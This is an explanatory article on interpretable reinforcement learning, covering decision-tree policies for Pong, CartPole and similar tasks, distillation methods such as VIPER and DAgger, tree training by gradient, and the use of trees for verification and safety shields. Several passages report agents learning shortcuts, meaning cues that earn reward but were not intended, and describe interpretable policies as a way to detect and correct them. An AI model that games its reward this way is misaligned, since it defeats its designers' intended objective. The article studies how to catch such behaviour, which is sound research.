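# Interpretable reinforcement-learning architectures: understanding agents and safeguarding deployment

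## What is an interpretable policy, and what are its two uses?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained strong players of Go and video games this way, and controllers for robots. In most of these systems, a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can tell why from the network's weights. Researchers in interpretable reinforcement learning try to build agents whose choices a person can follow, by giving the decision rule, or policy, a readable form such as a small decision tree, a formula or a short program.

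### Pong as an example

The field's basic vocabulary is easiest to pick up from a game. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a stripped-down version of Atari's Pong. A ball bounces around a screen, a paddle slides along the bottom edge, and the game ends when the ball reaches the bottom at a spot the paddle does not cover. The *state* describes the game at one moment, here with five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, and the position of the paddle. The agent has three *actions*: left, right and stay. The aim is to keep playing for as long as possible, so a natural *reward* is one point for every time step with the ball in play. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, meaning one game from start to finish. (Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward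 *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ a little below 1.)

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The *Q-function*, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on.

In Bastani and colleagues' settings, the screen is 30 units wide and the paddle reaches 4 units to either side of its centre. Suppose the paddle moves one unit per step. The ball is at height 10 and horizontal position 20, falling two units per step and drifting right by one, so it will land at 25 in five steps. A paddle centred on 20 has to get past 21 to catch it, which takes two moves to the right. The paddle can stay put for now and still catch the ball, so under a competent policy "right" and "stay" have much the same Q-value. Three steps later, with the paddle still at 20, "stay" is worth only the two points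 left before the miss, while "right" is worth all the reward the agent can still earn. An agent that has learned the Q-function can take the action with the highest value, so a Q-function also gives a policy.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy or the Q-function. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) trained Atari agents with a fairly small network that had two hidden layers of 64 units each. A network of that shape with the toy game's five inputs and three outputs has 4,739 weights and biases. We can read every one of these numbers, but none of them stands for "the ball will land to the right", and each action results from thousands of multiplications that mix all the inputs together.

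A person might instead write a policy that, while the ball is falling, computes the point where it will meet the bottom edge, $x + v_x \cdot y/|v_y|$. The policy moves the paddle towards that point and keeps it still once it is there. A reader can follow this rule and see, without playing a game, that it ignores the side walls. When the ball is about to bounce off the right edge, the paddle will move too far right.

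### A property of the policy, or an account of it

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) observes that researchers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and proposes to keep them apart. It defines interpretability as a passive quality of a model. The landing-point rule is interpretable because it is short and uses familiar quantities. Explainability is an activity that someone carries out on a trained model from outside, usually after the fact and often with a stand-in model. The journal version (2024) also distinguishes the two, calling interpretability an intrinsic property of a model and explainability a post-hoc operation. A post-hoc explanation of a Pong network might be a heat map over the screen, a sentence in English, or a decision tree trained to imitate the network.

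Post-hoc explanations can carry useful information, but nothing guarantees that they are true. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that people's explanations of their own decisions can be informative even though their brains remain black boxes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) discusses systems that learn to justify an agent's moves from examples of justifications that people wrote. It warns that a plausible but invalid justification may raise people's trust in the agent without reflecting how the agent decided.

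A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network can be a post-hoc explanation or an interpretable policy, depending on how it is used. It is a post-hoc explanation if the network keeps choosing the actions and the tree only describes its behavior, and an interpretable policy if the tree replaces the network. Surveys tend to classify such trees by how they were made rather than how they are used. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works with a policy that is readable in its own form and 34 that train a readable surrogate for an opaque policy. It places VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' method for extracting trees, among the surrogates, although they used the tree as the controller because they wanted one they could prove things about, not an explanation of the network.

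Agents can also differ in which parts are readable. Glanois and colleagues name three: the inputs, the models of the environment and the task, and the decision-making. Pong's inputs are readable if they are positions and velocities instead of pixels. A readable model of the environment might include the rule that the ball reverses its horizontal velocity at a side wall. The reward function is a model of the task, and designers who cannot read it will struggle to check that it rewards the right thing. Decision-making covers the policy and the Q-function.

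An agent can be readable in some parts and opaque in others. In the fully symbolic variant of NEXUS, a design from *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), short rules choose a named skill, such as surfacing for oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest, and a neural network for that skill chooses the individual moves. Emunds and colleagues use rules to choose skills rather than moves because rules over individual moves grow too complex to read. A reader can therefore tell why the agent is surfacing, but not why it veered left on the way up.

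### Following one decision, taking in the whole

The usual test of whether a policy is readable enough is *simulatability*. In Lipton's version, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton noticed that this covers two different abilities, which in a decision tree are following one decision and understanding the whole model. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allow trees of up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. If a tree of that size is balanced, a person can get an action from it by making ten comparisons. To understand the whole policy, they would have to read 1,023 comparisons and remember how they nest, which is not feasible.

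*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both senses to policies, using computing time and program size as stand-ins for human effort. Which sense matters depends on the question. A reader can find out why the paddle just went left by following one path through the tree, but has to check every path to know whether the policy ever leaves the paddle motionless when it could have reached the ball.

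Lipton concludes from this that no class of model is interpretable in itself. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the claim that a policy is interpretable because it is a tree is incomplete without the tree's size. What counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Ringer and Tokic apply the same standard to policies. They think a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate, not merely explicit in form. For CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, they reduced a tree to six leaves, few enough to hold in one's head, without losing performance.

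### Objects instead of pixels

Lipton's companion notion, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. Atari agents commonly receive the last four frames of the game in grayscale at 84 × 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. A branch that tests whether pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.4 is explicit but has no intuitive meaning, so a tree made of such branches would not be interpretable even if it had only six leaves.

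The usual remedy in work on games is an *object-centric state*, a list of the objects on the screen with their properties. The software package OCAtari supplies such lists for Atari games, giving each object's category, position, width, height and colour. The list for Pong has three moving objects (the ball and two paddles) and two score displays. With this input, a branch can use a test that a person can read, such as whether the ball is above the paddle.

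Reducing the number of inputs is not enough to make an agent interpretable. An Atari console keeps the whole game in 128 bytes of memory, and some researchers have trained agents directly on those bytes. Delfosse and colleagues explain that such agents remain uninterpretable because a single byte may mix an object's orientation, offset and category, and because information can be spread over several memory values, as the player's position is in the game Kangaroo. OCAtari's faster extraction method decodes the bytes into objects. Its developers first worked out what each relevant byte controls by correlating memory with the picture and by changing bytes to see what moved.

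Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on eight games, giving them only the horizontal and vertical positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. These agents did as well as agents trained on pixels or better. However, the object lists omit static scenery, which OCAtari treats as background. This is harmless in Pong, since an agent can learn where the walls are, but in Ms. Pac-Man it leaves out the maze.

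A bigger limitation is that the agents in these experiments don't have to find objects in images themselves. OCAtari reads the objects from the emulator's memory, and Emunds and colleagues likewise give their agents the object lists directly. Two learned object detectors that Delfosse and colleagues tested on Atari frames did much worse than the memory-reading method, with average detection scores (F1, where 100 is perfect) of 31 and 77 against 94. A robot with a camera has no emulator memory to read, so it needs another way to turn images into objects, and if it uses a neural network for this, part of the opacity remains in that step. Still, the list of objects lets an engineer tell whether the agent erred because it misdetected the ball or because it had a bad rule. Bastani and colleagues, whose trees also take symbolic inputs, consider the restriction to such inputs reasonable for safety-critical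 systems, since most proofs about a controller need a model of its surroundings in those same terms anyway.

### To understand an agent, or to safeguard its deployment

People want readable policies for two purposes. One is to understand what an agent does, which cues it relies on, and why. The other is to safeguard a deployment by checking the policy, proving properties of it, repairing it or limiting it.

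An interpretable policy used to understand an agent must describe that agent accurately, though the agent need never leave the laboratory. When the policy is used as a safeguard, the version that someone checked must be the one that acts, and it doesn't have to resemble the network it came from.

A tree can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. Before pruning anything, Ringer and Tokic trained trees to imitate existing neural networks and compared the returns. In one version of LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the network averaged 149 ± 34 and the tree 233 ± 58. They suspect that the network had overfitted. The tree looks like the better controller, but it very probably misrepresents how the network lands in some way that matters, because two policies that acted alike would score alike.

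An explanation can also improve our understanding of an agent without making it safer. For example, a heat map might correctly reveal that a Pong network ignores the opponent's paddle, but knowing this doesn't change how the network acts.

The two uses also differ in how much a person has to read. Bastani and colleagues report trees of under 1,000 nodes, which may still be far too large for anyone to understand. This hardly matters for a proof, because a solver checks the tree. In the toy Pong game, their solver found a starting position from which the tree lost. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they could prove that the tree never loses. A solver can verify a tree of several hundred nodes in this way even if a person who reads it has little idea how it plays.

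*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats safety guarantees and the ability to understand a decision-making system's behaviour as separate requirements for trusting it. The paper represents a shield, a component that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions, as a hierarchy of decision trees. The top tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. A person can read the trees to see why the shield stepped in, but they don't explain why the agent selected the unsafe action.

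### Are interpretable agents worth building elsewhere?

Researchers in this field mostly justify their work by the need to deploy policies where errors have serious consequences. Glanois and colleagues open with autonomous driving and medicine, where people should be able to inspect a policy before it goes into service, and list ethical, legal, operational and usability concerns. Bastani and colleagues mention self-driving cars, robots and air traffic control. Ringer and Tokic write that opaque policies are typically not an option in settings that require verification and accountability. The experiments, however, use Pong, CartPole and simulated walking robots. There is some early work in healthcare, but much less than the papers' introductions suggest.

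InterpPol was a workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in August 2024. On its page, *Workshop on Interpretable Policies in Reinforcement Learning @ RLC-2024* (2024), the organisers reasonably asked whether researchers should confine interpretable solutions to domains such as healthcare, where transparency is imperative. InterpPol's *call for papers* (2024) suggested two practical advantages that trees might have over neural networks: better goal alignment and formal verification. Verification is a matter of deployment, but one might want to know whether any agent has learned the intended goal.

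*Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), gives the organisers' reasons for caring about interpretability. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts, which are cues that earn reward in training but that the designers didn't want the agent to rely on. These are hard to spot, and agents have learned them even in Pong. Post-hoc explanations have exposed many shortcuts, but they can be unfaithful to how the agent decides. A heat map shows which part of the screen matters, but not why. For example, a bright patch on the ball is equally consistent with an agent that tracks the ball's speed and one that uses only its position. Rules over objects and their relations, by contrast, let people both detect and correct shortcuts.

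The need for interpretability does not depend on high stakes. Lipton argues that if trust only meant confidence in a model's performance, a sufficiently accurate model would earn it and interpretability would serve no purpose. In Lipton's account, the demand for interpretability arises when the formal objective differs from what people really want. In reinforcement learning the formal objective is the reward, and an agent can earn full reward through a shortcut its designers did not intend, whether in a video game or in a hospital.

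Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that trees that imitate networks tend to grow deep and hard to read. They also note that methods that learn a readable policy directly can be unstable, lack theoretical grounding or need built-in assumptions, and that the field has no agreed definition of its goal. These drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits for someone whose only aim is a high score in a game.

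Interpretable policies have already helped people understand what an agent has learned. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) used tree-shaped programs to explain real farming strategies. In the same paper, people could read the programs that played Atari games and edit them to correct misaligned behaviour. The edits worked because they changed the program that was playing the game, whereas editing a separate copy made only to explain the agent would not have changed its behaviour.

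## How is an agent's policy made into a decision tree?

To pick an action with a decision tree, an agent starts at the top node, which compares one number from the state with a threshold. The result determines whether the agent takes the left or right branch to the next node, and the comparisons continue until it reaches a leaf, which holds the action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-leaf tree for CartPole. The top node tests which way the pole is turning, and the nodes below it test which way the pole leans. The two halves of the tree are almost the same, so the policy essentially pushes the cart towards the side on which the pole leans.

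An *axis-aligned* split compares one feature with one threshold. On a plot of the state, its boundary runs parallel to an axis, so a tree of such splits divides the states into boxes. An *oblique* split compares a weighted sum of features with the threshold, so its boundary can slant. In the toy Pong game, the right move depends on whether the ball will land to the right of the paddle. One oblique split can test whether the landing point minus the paddle's position is above zero. Unless an engineer supplies that difference as an input, an axis-aligned tree has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase of comparisons on the two positions, and a finer staircase needs more nodes. Oblique trees are therefore smaller, but each node is harder to read, since a weighted sum of eight sensor readings rarely has a clear meaning.

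Researchers make a tree policy either by distillation, which means training a neural network and fitting a tree to its behaviour, or by training a tree directly on the reward.

### Copying a trained network

The standard method for growing a tree from labelled examples is CART (classification and regression trees). It tries many features and thresholds, keeps the split that best separates examples with different labels, and repeats this within each branch. The most straightforward way to copy a network's policy is to run the network, record every state with the action it took, and run CART on these pairs.

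However, the list only covers states that the network gets into. A good Pong network keeps its paddle near the ball, so its games contain hardly any states with the paddle badly out of place. A tree that copies the network will eventually make a small mistake and end up in a state for which it has few examples. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the states in the list.

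Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, fitted ordinary trees to state-action pairs from their best agents as a baseline. On cart-pole, the agents scored a perfect 500 and the fitted tree scored 66.3. Plain copying worked better for Ringer and Tokic, who also describe fitting trees to a large collection of pairs generated by the teacher network. Their cart-pole tree averaged 488 out of 500, though it could have up to 1,024 leaves.

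DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, corrects the list of examples by adding states that the tree itself reaches. The first tree learns from the network's own games. That tree then plays, and the program records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. A new tree learns from the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. If a tree tends to leave the paddle too far left, the next round will include many such states, each with the network's move for recovering. The method needs an expert that can answer any number of questions about unusual situations, which is hard for a human but easy for a trained network.

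### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues found that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary. Basic DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad, so the tree uses nodes to match the network on choices that make no difference.

Choosing the policy that disagrees with the expert least often can select one that earns no reward. In one constructed example, the expert walks left almost to the end of a corridor, then steps down and collects a large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert only at that last turn, but it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right finds a reward almost as large at the other end, even though it disagrees with the expert nearly everywhere.

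VIPER uses the network's Q-function to tell which disagreements matter. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the network can expect from state $s$ onwards if it keeps playing, and the second term is what it can expect after taking the worst available action first. The weight is thus the most that a single wrong move could cost.

The falling ball from the toy Pong example illustrates the weight, with invented values. The ball is five steps from the bottom and the paddle has time to spare. Suppose $V(s)$ is 200, "right" and "stay" are worth 200, and "left" is worth 198. The weight is 200 − 198 = 2. Three steps later, the paddle still hasn't moved. Now $V(s)$ is 197 because "right" still avoids a miss, but "stay" and "left" are worth only the 2 points that remain before the miss. The weight is 197 − 2 = 195, so this critical state counts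 nearly a hundred times as much as the earlier, harmless one.

The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Let the current policy play a number of games. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every state in those games with the action the network would take, and add the results to the pile.
3. Draw a training set from the pile, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
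4. Grow a new tree on that training set with CART.
5. After the last round, keep whichever of the trees performs best in testing.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are DAgger, and the weighted draw in step 3 is new. A state in which all actions are equally good has weight zero, so it never enters the training set. The tree's action in that state may therefore differ from the network's, which is fine for a controller but less so for someone who wants the tree to explain the network.

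The weight assumes the tree takes the worst action in a state, although it might take a merely mediocre one. The exact loss from the tree's choice is $V(s) - Q(s,\pi(s))$. Bastani and colleagues prove that this loss, summed over the states the tree visits, equals the gap between the network's return and the tree's. Minimising this sum would be ideal, but it is awkward because the loss depends on which wrong action the tree picks. The worst-case weight is an upper bound on the loss that depends only on the state, so ordinary CART can use it. The drawback is that a state with one absurd action gets a high weight even though no tree would ever choose that action.

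Weighting the errors also has a theoretical benefit. Let $T$ be the length of a game, $\varepsilon$ the average training error and $u$ the most return that one wrong action can lose. DAgger's guarantee limits the loss in return to about $uT\varepsilon$. In cart-pole, one mistake can drop the pole and forfeit all later reward, so $u$ can be of order $T$, and the limit then grows with the square of the game's length. With the weighted error, the limit is $T\varepsilon$. Part of this improvement is only apparent, because $\varepsilon$ now includes how much return each mistake loses, but the limit really is lower if the tree is accurate in the critical states. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover VIPER, because it requires a learning method with properties that no known method for trees has. Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic.

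Some networks output action probabilities and have no Q-function. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value, so a state gets a high weight if the network assigns some action a very low probability. This seems a weaker signal of how much the choice of action matters, since a network can assign an action a very low probability even when the choice hardly matters.

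These tree sizes are from 2018. The number of comparisons can be calculated from the number of nodes, since every node in a binary tree is either a comparison or a leaf.

| Task | Method | Nodes | Comparisons | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | VIPER | 3 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | VIPER | 31 | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | VIPER | 769 | 384 | 21 | 21 |
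| Atari Pong | DAgger | 7,967 | 3,983 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | VIPER | 9,757 | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and its tree outputs numbers for the motors instead of choosing from a short list of actions.

The cart-pole tree is easy to read. The toy Pong tree would fit on a page, and a patient reader could understand it. The Atari Pong tree has 384 comparisons, too many to keep in mind, although any one decision takes at most 16 of them. A reader has no realistic chance of understanding the half-cheetah tree or DAgger's Pong tree.

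VIPER needed a decision tree with 31 nodes to draw level with its opponent in Pong, 127 to win by 20 points, and 769 to win by the full 21. The 127-node tree would be better for someone who wanted to understand how to play Pong and didn't need perfection.

### What distillation inherits from the teacher

How well a distilled tree performs depends on the network it was distilled from. Vos and Verwer used VIPER to distill trees of at most 16 leaves on 17 small tasks, always from a teacher network trained by Q-learning. In one task, Navigation3D, the agent has to cross a three-dimensional grid in which each cell has its own risk of making it disappear. The teacher never learned to get across, and both it and the tree scored 0.00. A network trained with PPO instead scored 53.20.

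A good expert policy can also be the wrong one for a small tree to imitate. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit of distance but has no potholes. The other two give the full reward but have potholes at fixed places, each of which deducts 5 points. An expert memorises the potholes and weaves between them. A shallow tree doesn't have enough comparisons to store all their positions, so it should stay in the first lane. VIPER's shallow trees imitated the expert's weaving and kept hitting potholes. Pruning the best deep tree for this road cannot produce the best shallow one.

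MoËT, by Vasic and colleagues (2019), extends VIPER with a mixture of trees, each for a different region of the state space. Each tree has a smaller region to cover, but a reader also has to understand how the mixture divides up the states. As Topin and colleagues point out, MoËT still approximates an expert, so it will do badly wherever trees approximate that expert badly.

### Trees with soft splits

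A tree that learns directly from the reward can find the best policy for its size, but this approach had produced poor results before 2018. When Bastani and colleagues tried fitted Q iteration, an older method that regrows a tree at every step, the tree scored only 104.3 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 games.

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters in whatever direction helps. This is hard to do with a decision tree. If a threshold in the tree moves from 0.10 to 0.11, the action stays the same in nearly every state and switches abruptly in the few states that fall between the two values. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to choose which way to move the threshold.

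Silva and colleagues get around this with a *differentiable* or *soft* tree. Each node computes

$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta^\top s - \phi)}},$$

where $\beta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, $\phi$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the split is. The result is a number between 0 and 1. Instead of sending the state down one branch, the node gives a share $\mu$ to one branch and the rest to the other, and the output is a blend of all the leaves. With a single node, the probability of an action is $\mu$ times its probability in one leaf plus $1-\mu$ times its probability in the other. Every parameter now has a usable gradient.

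They also compared Q-learning with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, for training such trees. In a chain of four states where the best threshold was 2.5, Q-learning had five points where the updates cancelled out and training could stall, and only one was correct. Policy-gradient methods had one such point, at about 2.465. This is one small example with a single threshold, but most later work on training trees has also used policy gradients.

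A soft tree is not a readable policy, because its splits are oblique (each combines several features) and every leaf contributes to every action. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree after training. At each node, they keep only the feature with the largest weight and rescale the threshold to match. At each leaf, they keep only the most likely action.

Hardening a soft tree can change which branch a state takes. In an invented example, a cart-pole node has weight 0.6 on the pole's angle, weight 0.5 on its angular velocity and a threshold of 0. The pole leans slightly left (−0.1) and is swinging right (0.3). The weighted sum is −0.06 + 0.15 = 0.09, so most of the state's share goes to the "greater than" branch. The hardened node ignores angular velocity and tests only the angle. Because −0.1 is below 0, the state goes down the other branch.

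The loss in performance from this conversion varies a lot between tasks. In Silva and colleagues' experiments, the cart-pole tree's score fell only from 500 to 499.5, while the lunar lander score fell from 97.9 to −88. In a small StarCraft II battle, the score of a rule list (a tree in which one branch of every node leads straight to an action) fell from 11.3 to 0.7.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, also hardened soft trees but got much worse results on cart-pole than Silva and colleagues, with the score falling from 500 to 128 after hardening. Part of the difference may be that Silva and colleagues hardened their best agents, whereas Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs. In both studies, the hardened tree that a person reads or deploys differs from the soft tree that learned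 the task.

### Hard splits from the start

SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' own method, keeps the tree hard throughout. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the agent acts, the node uses only the feature with the highest score and rounds the result of the comparison to 0 or 1, which makes the tree an ordinary axis-aligned one. When the program computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and the choice of a single feature and passes the gradient straight through. The resulting updates are slightly wrong but point in a useful direction, and over many updates another feature's score can overtake the current one's, so that the node switches to that feature.

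The rest is standard PPO, with the tree in place of the policy network. PPO also needs a *critic*, which estimates the expected return from each state and helps to judge whether an action turned out better than usual. Marton and colleagues leave the critic as a neural network because it isn't used to choose actions after training.

Hard trees are unstable to train because a change to the top split can reroute a large share of states at once. SYMPOL therefore starts with short rollouts between updates and lengthens them in stages, up to 128 times the initial number of steps. It also averages gradients over increasingly large batches.

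Marton and colleagues compared the approaches on several control tasks. They used a simplified version of VIPER to produce the distilled trees, which have a depth of up to 8.

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | −191 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −310 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 128 | −205 | −221 | −1,343 |
| Distilled tree | 476 | −75 | −150 | −854 |
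| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | −323 |

With redundant branches removed, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, compared with 291.6 for the distilled trees. A tree of that size has about 25 comparisons, few enough for a determined reader to follow. Training SYMPOL for a million steps took under 30 seconds on average, about as long as training a network.

SYMPOL avoids the information loss mentioned in its paper's title because it has no conversion step. But an accurate view of a policy is of limited use when the policy performs badly, and in LunarLander the tree scored −57 while the network scored 241. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree did far better on a version of the same task, but it was allowed many more leaves. Marton and colleagues concede that their method may not be ideal for tasks governed by physics, where the right decision boundary usually depends on several quantities at once. It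 does better in grid worlds, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava". In one room with a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

Marton and colleagues also ran SYMPOL with A2C, a second algorithm of the same family. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) claims that SYMPOL can be used with any gradient-based reinforcement-learning method, because it does not change the learning algorithm.

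Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, trains a decision tree without computing gradients through it. It begins with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the policy runs for 10,000 steps, and a critic network estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The program then computes target action probabilities for every state in the batch. If "right" did well in a state where the leaf gave it a 50% probability, the target might be 60%. CART grows a new tree to predict these targets, and the new tree replaces the old one if it improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, the policy has run for about 15 million steps.

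DTPO builds a new tree each round, so a bad split in an early round does no lasting harm. But each tree is fitted only to the current batch, and with a small batch it would lose what earlier trees had learned. DTPO therefore needs 10,000 steps per round, and up to 50,000 for harder tasks.

DTPO's splits are always hard, but its leaves hold probabilities during training, so getting one action per leaf requires rounding them. Vos and Verwer test a rounded copy of the tree every ten iterations and return the best one. Rounding can still hurt performance, but the score they report is for the rounded tree they return.

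When trees are limited to 16 leaves, neither DTPO nor VIPER is clearly better. On CartPole, DTPO averaged 493.75, compared with 367.10 for VIPER, whose weak teacher scored only 305.57. In Navigation3D, where VIPER's teacher had learned nothing, DTPO scored 49.30. But on a 12 × 12 version of Frozen Lake, a slippery maze with holes, VIPER reached the goal in 62% of games and DTPO in 15%. VIPER also did better on Pendulum, scoring −207 to DTPO's −628. VIPER tends to do better where Q-learning works well, and DTPO where policy gradients work well. An engineer could reasonably try both and keep the better tree.

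Vos and Verwer also varied the number of leaves to see how small a good tree can be. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal performance on CartPole, 8 on a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake and 16 on Pendulum. When the pole starts hanging down and the cart must swing it up, the tree needs 64 or 128 leaves (the paper gives both figures). They say even a smaller tree for this task may be too large to interpret fully, although parts of it are clear. Its first splits divide the track into left, middle and right, and the rules for the two ends mirror each other.

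### Changing the task instead of the tree

Topin and colleagues keep the neural network but change the task it learns. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). In their *iterative bounding* version (IBMDP), the agent sees only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state. At the start of every turn, these bounds span the feature's whole range. The agent can then take a real action or accept a small penalty to test a feature against a value, which tightens one of the bounds.

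In an example with a single feature, the ball's horizontal position on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent starts with the bounds 0 and 1 and tests whether the position is at most 0.5. It is, so the bounds become 0 and 0.5. The agent then tests at the new midpoint, 0.25. The position is higher, so the bounds become 0.25 and 0.5. The agent now moves left instead of testing again. The game advances by one step, and the bounds reset to 0 and 1.

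The agent's tests trace a path down a decision tree. Each test and its outcome lead to a definite set of bounds, which corresponds to a node. To extract the tree, a program first feeds the widest bounds to the network. If the output is a real action, the node is a leaf. If it is a test, the program creates a comparison and repeats the process for both outcomes. The resulting tree matches the network exactly, so it can replace the network.

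Standard algorithms need an adjustment because they estimate an action's value partly from the agent's next observation. After a real action, that observation is always the same set of widest bounds, so it provides no useful information. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second Q-function that takes the full state as input and use it to evaluate the actions chosen using the first, but leave it out of the final policy.

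The penalty for testing discourages needless comparisons. In a crafting task with seven items, the best variant's trees had an average depth of 3.92 and earned the same reward as VIPER's, which were about 6 deep. On the pothole road, that variant averaged 49.18 out of a possible 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. When the experimenters limited the depth, the learned policy was to stay in the first lane.

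These are very small problems. The pothole road has one feature, and the crafting task has only yes-or-no features. On cart-pole, the largest familiar task in the paper, VIPER had already scored a perfect 200 with trees of depth two. Marton and colleagues write that the bounding version of a task is harder to learn than the original, which can make the method scale poorly and confine it to very simple tasks. This is plausible because the agent has to learn which questions to ask as well as how to use the answers, and must act without seeing the full state. Vos and Verwer add that the method requires a complete specification of the environment. That seems too strong, since Topin and colleagues trained with ordinary algorithms that learn from experience, although they do require separate features with known upper and lower limits.

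### Smaller trees and longer plans

Work from 2026 tries to make trees like these more useful to a reader. Ringer and Tokic prune the distilled tree because it tends to grow as large as its limit allows. Their CartPole trees, for example, grew far larger than the task needed.

Three ways of pruning the tree were tested. One lowers the maximum depth. Another turns a node into a leaf when nearly all the examples that reach it have the same action. The third, which did best in most tasks, counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes and plays the game again to check whether the return has held up. If it has not, the program restores the nodes and tries removing each half of the batch separately. After every cut, any comparison whose two leaves hold the same action is replaced by a single leaf.

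The replay is necessary because a rarely visited node may be the one that keeps the agent from losing the game. VIPER's weights address the same problem. The experimenter sets how much return the tree may lose. In a hypothetical example, the original tree scores 500, each step may lower the score by at most 25 points, and no tree may score below 450. If the current tree scores 480, the next one must score at least 455.

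For a lunar lander with continuous thrust, a tree with 1,024 leaves averaged a return of 236.5, where 200 counts as solving the task. Pruning to 116 leaves lowered the average to 137.9, but pruning further to 32 leaves raised it to 206.4. Ringer and Tokic suggest that trees can improve when pruning removes branches that had overfitted. But the standard deviations run from about 90 to over 160, so the dip and recovery may well be noise. Still, it seems safe to say that a tree with 31 comparisons landed the craft nearly as well as one with 1,023. The trees did worse at controlling walking robots. Even before pruning, the tree for the two-legged Walker2d averaged 1,815, less than half the network's 3,917.

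Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) argue in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* that a tree shows only what the agent will do now, while a supervisor wants to know what it will do next. Each leaf of their tree therefore outputs the next ten actions instead of one.

There are two ways to train the tree. In *temporal ensemble*, the agent makes a new ten-step plan at every step and carries out a weighted average of the actions its last ten plans scheduled for that step. In *temporal prediction*, it carries out only the first action of each plan, and the other nine are trained to predict the agent's later actions. The tree also changes shape during training, gaining a leaf when rewards are low and learning has stalled, and losing leaves that the agent rarely reaches.

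Hirota and colleagues combined the two routes to a tree by distilling one from a network and then training it further on the reward. On a lunar lander task with added wind and noise, the ensemble tree averaged 160.8 when trained from scratch, compared with 247.5 for a plain one-step tree. A tree distilled from a planning network averaged 129.4, but further training on the reward raised its score to 258.4. The same procedure raised the prediction version's score from 175.9 to 246.2. The best of these trees matched neural networks in three of the four test tasks and scored 12 to 27 points lower in the windy one, though with only three training runs each.

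An engineer can check a plan before the agent finishes carrying it out. Hirota and colleagues fed the planned actions into a model of the windy lander to predict whether they would end in a crash. Across 96 landing attempts, this predicted 15 of the 17 crashes about seven steps ahead, but it also raised false alarms in 29 of the 79 successful landings.

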